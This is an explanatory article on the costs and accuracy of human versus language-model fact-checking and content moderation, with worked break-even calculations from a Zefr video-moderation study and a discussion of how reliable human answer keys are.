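# Paying People or Building Models to Verify Information

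## What verification work is and who pays for it

Verification work, paid or unpaid, means deciding whether a piece of information is true or breaks a rule, and giving reasons for the decision. Newspapers, fact-checking organisations and online platforms employ people to do it. Many of them now give part of the work to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to respond to written instructions, because a model costs far less per item. Whether the switch saves money overall depends on how often the model errs, what each error costs and who pays for it. In the longer term, it may also depend on whether enough people still learn to verify information, since they learn by doing the work and somebody has to be able to tell when the models are wrong.

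### Newsrooms, fact-checkers and moderators

The oldest form of the work takes place inside newsrooms, before publication. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (Juneja and Mitra, 2022), an interview study of 16 fact-checking teams, describes an early case in which *Time* magazine set up a research department to verify every printed word before an issue went out. An in-house checker corrects a colleague's draft, partly to protect the publisher from legal liability (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025, *Show Me the Work*).

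Fact-checkers judge whether specific claims already in circulation are true, and publish each judgement with its evidence as a fact-check. One Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues that she could not verify a number herself, so she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic.

Content moderators decide whether a post, video or advertisement breaks a platform's rules, and act on the decision. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes TikTok's removal of a video in which one of Full Fact's staff gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it under a rule against violent and criminal behaviour, without disputing anything the fact-checker said. It rejected an appeal, then reinstated the video after Full Fact complained in public,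 and attributed the removal to a moderation error.

Moderators often need to know only what a post shows and what the rules forbid, not whether the post is true. For example, a nude photograph breaks a rule against nudity whether or not its caption is accurate. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, defines content moderation as action against content that is illegal or that conflicts with the provider's own terms. Neither ground requires the content to be false. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, used a language model to sort the written rules of 31 large online services into the categories that platforms use for reporting under the Act. Of 6,225 assignments, 161 (2.6%) went to the category for civic discourse and elections, where one would look for rules on political falsehood. This count is rough because the model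 assigned categories too freely. Some rules in other categories also depend on whether content is true. For example, 587 assignments went to scams and fraud, where a moderator may need to find out whether an offer is genuine.

Removals show a similar pattern. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches*. TikTok attributed 21.2% of these removals to sensitive or mature themes and 1.6%, or about 2.8 million videos, to misinformation. The shares are only a guide because TikTok chooses the categories.

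A single post can also go through both fact-checking and moderation. Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the programme that Meta runs outside the United States, in which independent fact-checkers give posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads ratings such as false, altered or partly false. Meta leaves the judgement of truth to the fact-checkers, who never remove anything. It then labels the post, shows it to fewer people and penalises accounts that repeatedly share such material.

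### The steps of a check

Researchers usually divide fact-checking into choosing a claim, finding evidence, reaching a verdict and writing it up. A cost comparison also has to include publishing or enforcing the result and hearing objections.

In-house checkers hardly have to choose what to check, because they are given a draft. Fact-checkers choose from trending posts and tips from the public, and much of that work is routine. Six of the ten professionals whom Warren and colleagues interviewed used software to monitor social media for checkable claims. They did not much mind its mistakes, since a missed or useless suggestion does little harm and other tools do the same job. Looking up whether someone has already checked a claim is also routine.

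Finding evidence takes the most effort, and local knowledge matters. Software can transcribe a speech or pull relevant passages from a long file, though a Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that most AI tools could not understand his accent. Fact-checkers also want primary sources, which are not always online. A Polish fact-checker working on migration figures would ask migration officials for a statement rather than rely on a newspaper that quoted them. Juneja and Mitra found that in some countries the government information a checker needs is unavailable, hard to obtain or out of date, so the check depends on knowing whom to call. Even well-supplied organisations differ in how much they rely on contacts. In the fieldwork for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Full Fact generally worked from documents, while a mainstream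 news organisation turned to experts by default to preserve its reputation for impartiality. Its staff remembered from earlier checks which experts to ask.

Some verdicts follow directly from the evidence, as when an official table contradicts a quoted number. But many false claims contain some truth, and experienced checkers found it hard to explain how they decide. One who had done the job for almost six years said their mind had become ingrained to the work. A Polish organisation publishes only when everyone on the team agrees, to guard against bias. Moderators have a similar difficulty, because the same words can promote violence or warn against it. Full Fact suspects that TikTok's software reacted to the theme of a Full Fact video and failed to detect its intent.

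What counts as an explanation varies a good deal. The experts interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) wanted an article that shows why the evidence contradicts the claim, with sources that readers can consult. One fact-checker in Warren and colleagues' study avoided paid recognition tools so that readers could repeat the check. Platforms in the EU must send users a statement of reasons for each restriction. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of these statements are based on the platform's own terms rather than a law, and earlier studies found much of the free text formulaic. A machine can produce such a statement far more easily than it can write the article the experts wanted.

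Enforcement is the most mechanical step. After fact-checkers rate a post, Meta's software finds copies of it and labels them too. It generally doesn't label posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can change whether the claim is true.

Appeals need a person who has the authority to overrule the first decision and must answer for the second. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People appeal when they think they have a case, so 30% is not the error rate of moderation as a whole. People who object to the work of publishers and fact-checkers may request a correction or sue. Lawsuits affected 20.4% of the organisations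 surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). An organisation that relied on a model has to defend the decision itself, because nobody can sue the model.

### Who pays, and why too little checking happens

Newsrooms get most of their revenue from readers and advertisers. In the survey for *World Press Trends Outlook 2025-2026*, published by WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, readers supplied 36.4% of revenue (22.4% from print and 14.0% from digital circulation) and advertisers supplied 38.2% (21.2% from print and 17.0% from digital). Events, licensing and other sources supplied the remaining 25.4%. This money pays for the whole publication, so checking competes with everything else in the budget.

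Fact-checking organisations sell very little to readers. On average, grants made up 46.2% of their revenue in 2025 and Meta's fact-checking programme another 34.3%. The income from Meta has become less secure since the company ended the programme in the United States. Platforms pay for their own moderation out of general revenue, which for the largest social networks comes mostly from advertising. No outside customer buys moderation as a separate product, so each platform decides, within the law, how much to spend and what standard is good enough.

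Economists have a general reason to expect too little spending on verification, because accurate information is close to a *public good*. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its producer cannot easily withhold it from people who do not pay. A newspaper can put an article behind a paywall, but anyone who reads it may repeat the facts in it. Most fact-checkers do not try to charge readers. Of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed, 96.4% had no paywall on any fact-check. Full Fact tells its readers that its checks are "free to read but not to produce".

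Suppose a fact-check costs $400 and is worth five cents to each of 20,000 readers. It is worth 20,000 × $0.05 = $1,000 in total, so producing it would leave people $600 better off overall. But no single reader will pay more than five cents, and each reader gets the same benefit if somebody else pays.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A fact-check that stops a rumour also helps people who never read the fact-check. A platform that carries a false health claim earns advertising money from the views, while the person who acts on the claim bears the harm. A platform that counts only its own costs will therefore check less than its users collectively would want. This problem is smaller for checking before publication, because the publisher can be sued for libel and so has its own reason to check.

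Buyers also have trouble judging what they get. A reader would have to redo most of a check to find out whether it was sound, and a reader who could do that would hardly need the check. Careless work is cheaper and looks much the same as careful work. The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles partly addresses this by requiring members to disclose their methods, funding and correction policies, and to document each check so that others can replicate it. Cheap models lower the cost of producing a check but don't help buyers judge its quality, so buyers may not notice if quality falls along with the price.

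### What a language model does when it checks something

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, calculating from the text so far what is likely to come next. To check a claim, a person or program gives the model the claim and asks for a verdict and reasons. To moderate a post, they give it the post and the rule to apply. The model generates the verdict like any other text, from patterns in its training material, which may be mistaken or older than the claim. This is one reason models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

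Retrieval means giving a model documents found by a search, so that it can draw on them as well as its training. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 studies, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) count retrieval among the key techniques for making answers factual, partly because it lets the model cite sources that a person can open. The quality of the answer therefore depends on the search. Warren and colleagues point out that automated systems have tended to retrieve Wikipedia pages, news stories and existing fact-checks, while human checkers look for court documents and raw data. A search also cannot find information that an official would give only by phone.

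Journalists mostly treat AI verification tools as a first pass. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, describes tools that flag possible problems while people decide the complex cases. Several local reporters interviewed for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) did not trust AI with fact-checking.

### Precision, recall and F1

Ranucci and colleagues' sorting of platform rules shows how such a check runs and how to score it. They split the documents into passages of up to 8,000 characters and gave each one to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with category descriptions and 20 worked examples. For each category, the model had to answer "match" or "no match" and support any match with a quotation and reasons. One of the researchers then labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. With 14 categories per passage, that made 1,050 yes-or-no decisions.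 The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| | Researcher: category applies | Researcher: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: applies** | 17 | 40 |
| **Model: does not apply** | 23 | 970 |

*Precision* is the share of the checker's flags that were correct, here 17 ÷ (17 + 40) = 0.298. *Recall* is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag, or 17 ÷ (17 + 23) = 0.425. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. It runs from 0 to 1 and here equals (2 × 17) ÷ (2 × 17 + 40 + 23) = 0.351. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that agree with the researcher's, or (17 + 970) ÷ 1,050 = 0.940. A program that answered "no match" every time would have had a higher accuracy, 1,010 ÷ 1,050 = 0.962, without finding anything. All the labels came from one researcher with no formal legal training, so some of the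 model's apparent errors may be the researcher's.

The accuracy figures that platforms publish can mislead in the same way. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the scores that platforms reported to the EU for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. That recall means its systems missed almost half of what they should have caught, but accuracy still rounded to 100% because so few posts break a rule.

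Changing the denominator can also make a system look better than it is. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and calls this a measure of enforcement precision. Precision is usually calculated by dividing by the content removed. When the denominator is everything posted, a rate below 0.1% could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals in every 100 billion posts.

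Low precision hurts people whose legitimate posts are removed. When recall is low, more harmful posts stay up and hurt the people who see them. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it suits a buyer only if a wrongful removal and a missed violation do about the same damage.

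## How to compare the cost of a human check with a machine check

### The full cost of a check

The price of a check leaves out the cost of its mistakes. The full cost per item includes both:

Full cost per item = price per decision + (error rate × cost of an error)

The error rate is the share of items the checker gets wrong. The cost of an error is the harm from one wrong decision, measured in dollars, whoever bears it. Suppose a person charges $1.00 an item and gets 2% wrong, while a model costs $0.01 an item and gets 10% wrong. If an error costs $5, the person's full cost per item is $1.00 + 0.02 × $5 = $1.10 and the model's is $0.01 + 0.10 × $5 = $0.51. If an error costs $20, the person's full cost is $1.40 and the model's is $2.01.

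Somewhere between $5 and $20 the two come out equal. Setting one full cost equal to the other and solving for the cost of an error gives the break-even error cost:

Break-even error cost = (human price − model price) ÷ (model error rate − human error rate)

In the example, people and the model cost the same overall when an error costs $0.99 ÷ 0.08, or about $12.40. People are the cheaper choice only when an error costs more than that. The formula applies if people cost more per check and make fewer mistakes. If the model costs less and makes no more mistakes than people, it is cheaper whatever an error costs.

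A checker can make a mistake by flagging something acceptable (a false alarm) or letting a violation through (a miss). If one error does more damage than the other, the last term of the full cost becomes the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm, plus the miss rate times the cost of a miss.

### The Zefr study

Few studies publish both the price and the accuracy of people and models on the same items. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) does. It was written by employees of Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their advertisements away from unsuitable videos, which the trade calls brand safety. When a check raises a false alarm, the maker of an acceptable video loses some advertising. When it misses an unsuitable video, an advertisement appears next to something the advertiser wanted to avoid.

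The researchers collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in a dozen languages, with 500 for each of three risk categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Children's content counts as a risk because some advertisers, such as alcohol brands, want to avoid children or cannot legally target them. Professional reviewers judged 823 of the videos risky and 677 safe.

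Six models then judged the same videos without any training examples. Each received the title, description, thumbnail and transcript. The Gemini models also received the clip itself, while the GPT and Llama models received still frames from it. The researchers turned the rules for each category into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video features alcohol, and a yes to any of them put the video in that category. They calculated the cost of the Gemini and GPT models from the providers' prices, the cost of Llama from the price of renting a machine, and the cost of the reviewers by multiplying review time by hourly pay.

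The first four columns of figures below come from the study. The last three are calculated from them.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost | False alarms | Misses | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 | 16 | 25 | – |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 | 117 | 41 | $8.10 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 | 154 | 16 | $7.10 |
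| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 | 129 | 33 | $7.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 | 61 | 123 | $6.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 | 44 | 140 | $3.90 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 | 106 | 115 | $2.90 |

The human reviewers cost about 65 cents a video and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite about 2 cents. GPT-4o cost 15 times as much as Flash-Lite but made more mistakes, partly because it identified only 64% of the videos showing death, injury or conflict. *GMP* (2026), a later test of models on content moderation, also found that more expensive models are not consistently more accurate, and that mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic.

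Many of the models' mistakes came from taking a word out of context. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". The models generally did worse in languages other than English. Human reviewers also made mistakes, and one passed a clip about a fictional serial killer that every model classified correctly.

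### The break-even error cost

With a recall of 0.97, the reviewers found 0.97 × 823 = 798 of the risky videos and missed 25. With a precision of 0.98, they must have flagged 798 ÷ 0.98 = 815 videos, of which about 16 were safe, so they made about 41 errors. By the same calculation, Flash-Lite found 782 risky videos, missed 41 and flagged 117 safe ones, so it made 158 errors.

Choosing Flash-Lite over people saves $974 − $28 = $946 but adds 158 − 41 = 117 errors. That is a saving of $946 ÷ 117, or about $8, per extra error. People are the cheaper choice if each error costs more than that.

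The result is approximate because the published scores are averages over the three categories, rounded to two decimal places. With rounding alone, the result could be anywhere from about $7 to $9.50. Calculating each category separately and adding up the errors also gives about $8.

False alarms and misses rarely cost the same. Flash-Lite's extra errors are about 101 false alarms and 16 misses, so people are cheaper when 101 × (cost of a false alarm) + 16 × (cost of a miss) exceeds $946. If misses cost nothing, a false alarm would have to cost more than about $9.40 to justify paying people. If false alarms cost nothing, a miss would have to cost almost $60. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the break-even point is about $3.60 for a false alarm and $36 for a miss.

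GPT-4o-mini has the opposite weakness, missing 98 more risky videos than the reviewers but raising only about 45 more false alarms. A buyer who cares only about misses should therefore pay for people if each miss costs about $10 or more. The same buyer would never choose people over Gemini-2.0-Flash, which missed fewer risky videos than the reviewers did and cost 6% as much. F1 does not show this difference, since the two Gemini 2.0 models have the same score.

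### How far to trust the $8

Zefr has a commercial interest in the subject, since The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025) describes it as an AI brand-protection business. The human benchmark was also internal. A senior colleague rechecked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, so the 0.98 figure measures how often reviewers agreed with that colleague (the next section discusses the problems with such answer keys). Reviewers and models both judged only the first 60 seconds of longer videos, which keeps the comparison fair but gives little evidence of how well either would judge a long video in full.

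Pay multiplied by review time understates the cost of a human check because it leaves out recruiting, training and managing reviewers. The bill for the models also understates the cost of a machine check, since it leaves out the engineers who wrote the questions and tested the answers.

The break-even also depends on the share of videos that are risky. In Zefr's sample 55% were risky, but almost everything in a platform's ordinary traffic is acceptable, so false alarms have many more chances to occur. Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 17% of the safe videos, and the reviewers 2.4%. If those rates held in traffic where only 2.7% of videos were risky, Flash-Lite would make about 218 more errors than the reviewers per 1,500 videos, and the break-even would fall to about $4.30. The rates may well be lower in practice, because safe videos drawn from a risk category probably look more like violations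 than the average video does.

### The same sum with 2026 models and prices

All the models in the study are now several generations old. Google Cloud's *model versions* page lists 1 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini-2.0-Flash, so nobody can pay to reproduce that exact result any more.

Providers publish their prices for newer models and charge by the token, which is a piece of a word or a small part of an image or video. Google takes 50% off for batches of requests that can wait. Flash-Lite read about 832 million tokens in the Zefr study. At the batch prices Google Cloud listed in late November 2026, the same number of tokens would cost about $125 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ($0.15 per million). With Gemini 4 Carbon, a far stronger model, they would cost about $1,664 at the price in force from 1 December ($2.00 per million), which is more than the reviewers cost.

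Most of this expense is avoidable. At Google's rate of 258 tokens per second, a minute of video is about 15,500 tokens, but the study used about 528,000 video tokens per clip. The researchers must have sent each clip about 34 times, apparently once for every yes-or-no question. Asking all the questions in one request would cut the Gemini 4 Carbon bill to roughly $49, though the answers might change.

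Nobody has published how these newer models score on Zefr's videos, so their number of errors has to be estimated as a range. If Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cost $125 and made the same 158 errors as its predecessor, the break-even cost per error would be ($974 − $125) ÷ 117, or about $7.30. If it made half as many errors, the break-even would be about $22. If it made 41 or fewer, it would be cheaper than people whatever an error cost. A modest gain in accuracy therefore affects the comparison more than a fourfold rise in price.

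A newer comparison, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), tested models on posts instead of videos, using 4,000 from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. With the full policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $40.68 for all 4,000 posts, or about 1 cent each, and GPT-5.6 Terra cost $62.65. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra only a list of labels cut its cost to $17 because it had less to read, but the models were more accurate with detailed rules.

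In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 unsafe ones. Gemini's precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.67 imply about 15 false alarms and 9 misses, or 24 errors. The researchers don't report a price for human work. Suppose people charged Zefr's 65 cents a post and made no mistakes. They would cost about $639 more than Gemini per 1,000 posts and avoid 24 errors, so the extra cost would be justified if avoiding an error were worth at least $27 or so. But a short post takes less time to check than a minute of video, and at 10 cents a post the break-even value would fall below $4. The result therefore depends heavily on the human price, and the estimate of 24 errors is uncertain because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts.

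Bluesky's existing moderation system, which combines software and people, made about as many errors as Gemini in the same sample. It missed about 24 of the 27 unsafe posts and raised no false alarms. Replacing it with Gemini would remove about 15 misses and add about 15 false alarms. Leaving aside the price of running each system, Gemini is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

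### Sending some items to people

A buyer need not choose between people and a model. Many systems let a model decide most items and send the rest to a person, which is called escalation. The full cost per item is then:

Model price + (share escalated × (human price + human error rate × cost of an error)) + (share kept × model error rate on kept items × cost of an error)

The model's error rate here covers only the items the system doesn't escalate to people. Escalation works when that rate is well below the model's error rate on all items, which means the system is sending people the items the model would have got wrong.

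Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the cost and errors. Gemini-2.0-Flash flagged about 960 of the 1,500 videos. Having reviewers check those at $0.65 each would cost $624, plus $56 for the model, or about $680. If reviewers were as accurate on flagged videos as on the whole set, they would remove all but about 4 of the 154 false alarms but wrongly clear about 24 risky videos. Adding the 16 risky videos the model missed gives about 44 errors, three more than reviewers made when they checked every video, for $294 less.

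On these figures, Flash-Lite alone is cheapest when an error costs less than about $6, and the combination remains cheaper than either Flash-Lite or people alone at error costs well above $8. The point at which it stops being cheaper is uncertain because videos that fool a model may fool people too. If reviewers wrongly upheld 10% of the false alarms, the combination would make about 56 errors, and people alone would become cheapest at about $20 an error. Jon Morra, Zefr's chief AI officer and one of the researchers, told The Register that a mix of people and AI was the most economical approach.

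A finer method escalates items one at a time, according to how likely the model is to be wrong. Sending an item to a person pays when:

Model's chance of error > (human price ÷ cost of an error) + human error rate

If a human review costs 65 cents, reviewers make errors 2.7% of the time, and each error costs $8, a human check is worth paying for when the machine's chance of error is above about 11%. If each error costs $80, that threshold falls to 3.5%, so people would review many more items.

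The model's chance of error is hard to know. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to estimate it from signals such as the probability the language model assigned to its answer and the confidence it reported. In a test set of about 300 videos from the Zefr dataset, with 45 errors, their method escalated 80 of GPT-4o-mini's decisions. They report that this cut the expected cost from $42 to $22.

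That saving disappears when the costs are simply added up. The $42 is the cost of leaving all 45 errors in place, or about 93 cents each, and the researchers priced a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error, or 60 cents. The 80 reviews alone would then cost about $48, more than all the errors put together. The published figure is lower because the formula removes the cost of each error a reviewer catches, then subtracts it a second time. The method is still useful where errors cost more. It caught about 36 of the 45 errors, a number inferred from the published figures. At $8 an error, it would have reduced a loss of $360 to about $120, including the cost of the reviews.

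### When building a system pays

So far the sums assume that a model is ready to use. A company that builds its own system must first pay for labelled examples, computing time, engineers and testing. These are fixed costs, since they are the same whether the system then checks a thousand items or a billion. Building pays once the savings on each item have covered them:

Build-or-pay volume = fixed cost ÷ (full cost per item with people − full cost per item with the system)

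If the system's full cost per item is higher than that of people, no volume is large enough.

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has published part of such a calculation. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a description of each video for use in moderation. Training it took 120 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, and a smaller model that makes the final decisions learned from a million videos labelled by people. UNIVID costs about $180 to run per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that described violations about equally well. Commercial models also refused to describe some violating videos.

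The company does not say what the system cost to build, but a rough estimate is possible. A million labels at Zefr's 65 cents would cost about $649,000. UNIVID's running cost and speed imply a price of about $3.70 per chip-hour, so the training run would add about $14,000. The total of $663,000 is probably too low, because it leaves out the cost of engineers, testing and the staff who corrected the training descriptions.

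If the system made no more errors than people, it would recover the $663,000 cost of labelling the examples after about a million videos. If it made 117 more errors per 1,500 videos, as Flash-Lite did, and each extra error cost $5, it would take about 2.6 million videos. Compared with renting Gemini 2.5 Pro, building a system saves only a third of a cent per video, so recovering the cost would take about 200 million videos. TikTok removes almost that many in a quarter and checks far more. A newspaper or a fact-checking organisation will never reach such volumes and would do better to rent a model.

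Some fixed costs recur because old labels may no longer be right after a platform changes its rules. The system therefore has to pay for itself before the next major change. Yang and colleagues keep part of their system up to date by adding new cases, as moderators label them, to a store of about 100,000 past violations. A platform that employs moderators gets these labels as a by-product of their work, but would have to buy them if it let the moderators go.

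Renting a general-purpose model avoids most relabelling, because the operator can rewrite the instructions instead, but testing the model still requires human labels. At the rate of unsafe posts that Majumdar and colleagues found, a random sample would need about 3,700 posts to contain 100 unsafe ones. Labelling each post once at 65 cents would cost about $2,400.

Setting up an appeals process is a fixed cost, and hearing each appeal adds to the cost per decision. Because false alarms lead to appeals, a system that raises many of them will cost more to run than its token bill alone.

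### Who bears the error

Whoever chooses between people and a model usually ignores externalities, though they are part of the full cost. Suppose the two options break even when an error costs $8, and a platform bears 10% of the cost of its errors while its users bear the rest. The platform will prefer the model until an error costs $80 in total, because only then does its own share reach $8. If an error costs between $8 and $80, the platform will automate even though paying people would be cheaper for society.

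Zefr's estimate of the cost of an error can leave out losses to people who aren't its customers. Bachar and colleagues based the estimate on the business Zefr would lose if undetected mistakes drove customers away. The result was about 93 cents, far below $8, and on that basis automating is clearly right for Zefr. But Zefr's customers are advertisers, so when a harmless video loses its advertising, the estimate counts the creator's loss only if it also drives advertisers away.

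Whether a company counts false alarms affects which model it buys as well as whether it buys one. A company that ignores them would choose Gemini-2.0-Flash over people at any price, because the model misses fewer risky videos. The makers of safe videos would then face about 154 false alarms, compared with 16 from human reviewers.

When users appeal, the platform bears some of the cost of its mistakes. If reviewing an appeal takes as long as reviewing a Zefr video, it costs 65 cents. Platforms in the EU reverse about 30% of the decisions that users appeal, so each corrected mistake would cost them about $2.20. That is still well below $8, and the platform pays nothing when the user doesn't appeal. Fines or compensation could cover more of the difference if they rise with the number of wrong decisions.

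Reviewers see disturbing material, and Levi and colleagues cite research documenting harm to their well-being. If wages do not fully compensate them for that harm, the true cost of a human check is above 65 cents and the break-even is above $8. An employer who ignored the harm would keep using human reviewers for too long.

Many items would go unchecked without a model, because nobody would pay 65 cents to have a person look at them. Flash-Lite found 782 of the 823 risky videos for $28, but it also raised 117 false alarms. That is better than checking nothing unless a false alarm does nearly seven times as much harm as a miss.

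## What accuracy means when people write the answer key

The error counts in the Zefr study, like most published accuracy figures for verification, come from comparing a checker's decisions with labels that people wrote. Researchers treat these labels as the answer key, so an accuracy of 90% means that the checker agreed with them on 90% of the items. For example, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to a claim. A model that disagreed with PolitiFact was counted as wrong even if PolitiFact's rating was mistaken.

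### The limits of an answer key

Suppose an answer key is wrong about 5 of 100 claims. A checker that got all 100 right would score 95%, while one that matched the key on every claim, including the five mistakes, would score 100%. No checker can score higher than the key itself, so a model that is more accurate than the people who wrote the key will look less accurate than they are.

This nearly happened in the Zefr study, when one reviewer passed the clip about a fictional serial killer and all six models classified it correctly. If a senior reviewer had not corrected the label, the study would have counted the first reviewer as right and all six models as wrong. Labels outside the rechecked sample may also be wrong.

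Finding out whether a model is better than people requires a third judge to decide the cases on which they disagree, preferably without knowing who gave which answer. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tried part of this in *NewsBench*. They work mainly at Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI systems answer questions about news. Specialists with fact-checking experience and a model that could search the web each labelled claims from AI-written answers as true or false. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the model had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of these cases, they found that the model was right or that the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

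This is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds. The labelling rules told specialists to mark ambiguous claims as true, so the model's answers on those claims were wrong under the rules even where its objection was reasonable. The researchers do not separate the ambiguous claims from the ones the model got right. The review also covered disagreements in only one direction, so it could raise the model's score but not lower it.

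A second model is a cheaper judge than a person, but it may not be independent of the first. *Fact-check?* (2026) used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to recheck verdicts by Grok, the chatbot built into X. Among the posts Perplexity could resolve, it confirmed 149 of Grok's 177 "true" verdicts (84%) and 142 of its 178 "false" ones (80%). The researchers warn that these rates overstate Grok's accuracy wherever both models make the same mistake.

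### Agreement beyond chance

When two people label the same items, their rate of agreement shows how much the key depends on who wrote it. But raw agreement can be high by chance. If almost every post is acceptable, two reviewers who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if they never pick out the same violation. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

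An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the customary thresholds, under which an alpha of at least 0.8 counts as reliable agreement and one from 0.667 up to 0.8 counts as tentative.

Suppose two reviewers label 100 posts. Both find a violation in 5 posts, both approve 85, and they disagree about the other 10, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. Of their 200 labels, 20 are "violation" and 180 are "acceptable". The probability that two labels drawn at random differ is 2 × (20 ÷ 200) × (180 ÷ 199) = 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.181) = 0.45, although the reviewers agreed on 90% of the posts.

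Suppose instead that both find a violation in 45 posts, both approve 45, and they again disagree about 10. They still agree on 90%, but the disagreement expected by chance rises to 0.503 and alpha rises to 0.80. The same raw agreement is more impressive when violations are common, because less of it would be expected by chance.

Many studies use kappa, a similar statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages, partly because scams were rare. A high alpha or kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers who learned the same mistaken rule can agree perfectly.

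### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers agree more often about whether a claim is true than about how false it is. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two outlets usually agreed on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the "half true" or "mostly false" range. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outlets agreed on 49 of 77 overlapping fact-checks (64%). It also cites a study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 election, which found agreement on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks (68%).

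Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found a similar rate and then looked for the causes. An algorithm matched 749 claims that the American fact-checker Snopes had reviewed with claims that PolitiFact had reviewed. The two gave the same rating to 521 (69.6%). The researchers read the other 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
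|---|---|
| Snopes has more rating categories | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed on a key point | 57 |
| Snopes found a claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes rated the claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants mostly true. PolitiFact rated it mostly false because "anyone" could include any American.

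The figure of one contradiction in 749 pairs probably overstates fact-checkers' consistency, because the researchers decided which differences to excuse after seeing the ratings. But the 69.6% agreement rate is too low, because 57 of the pairs were not really the same claim. Without those, the organisations gave the same rating about 75% of the time. A model scored against exact labels would lose points for many differences that Lee and colleagues consider minor.

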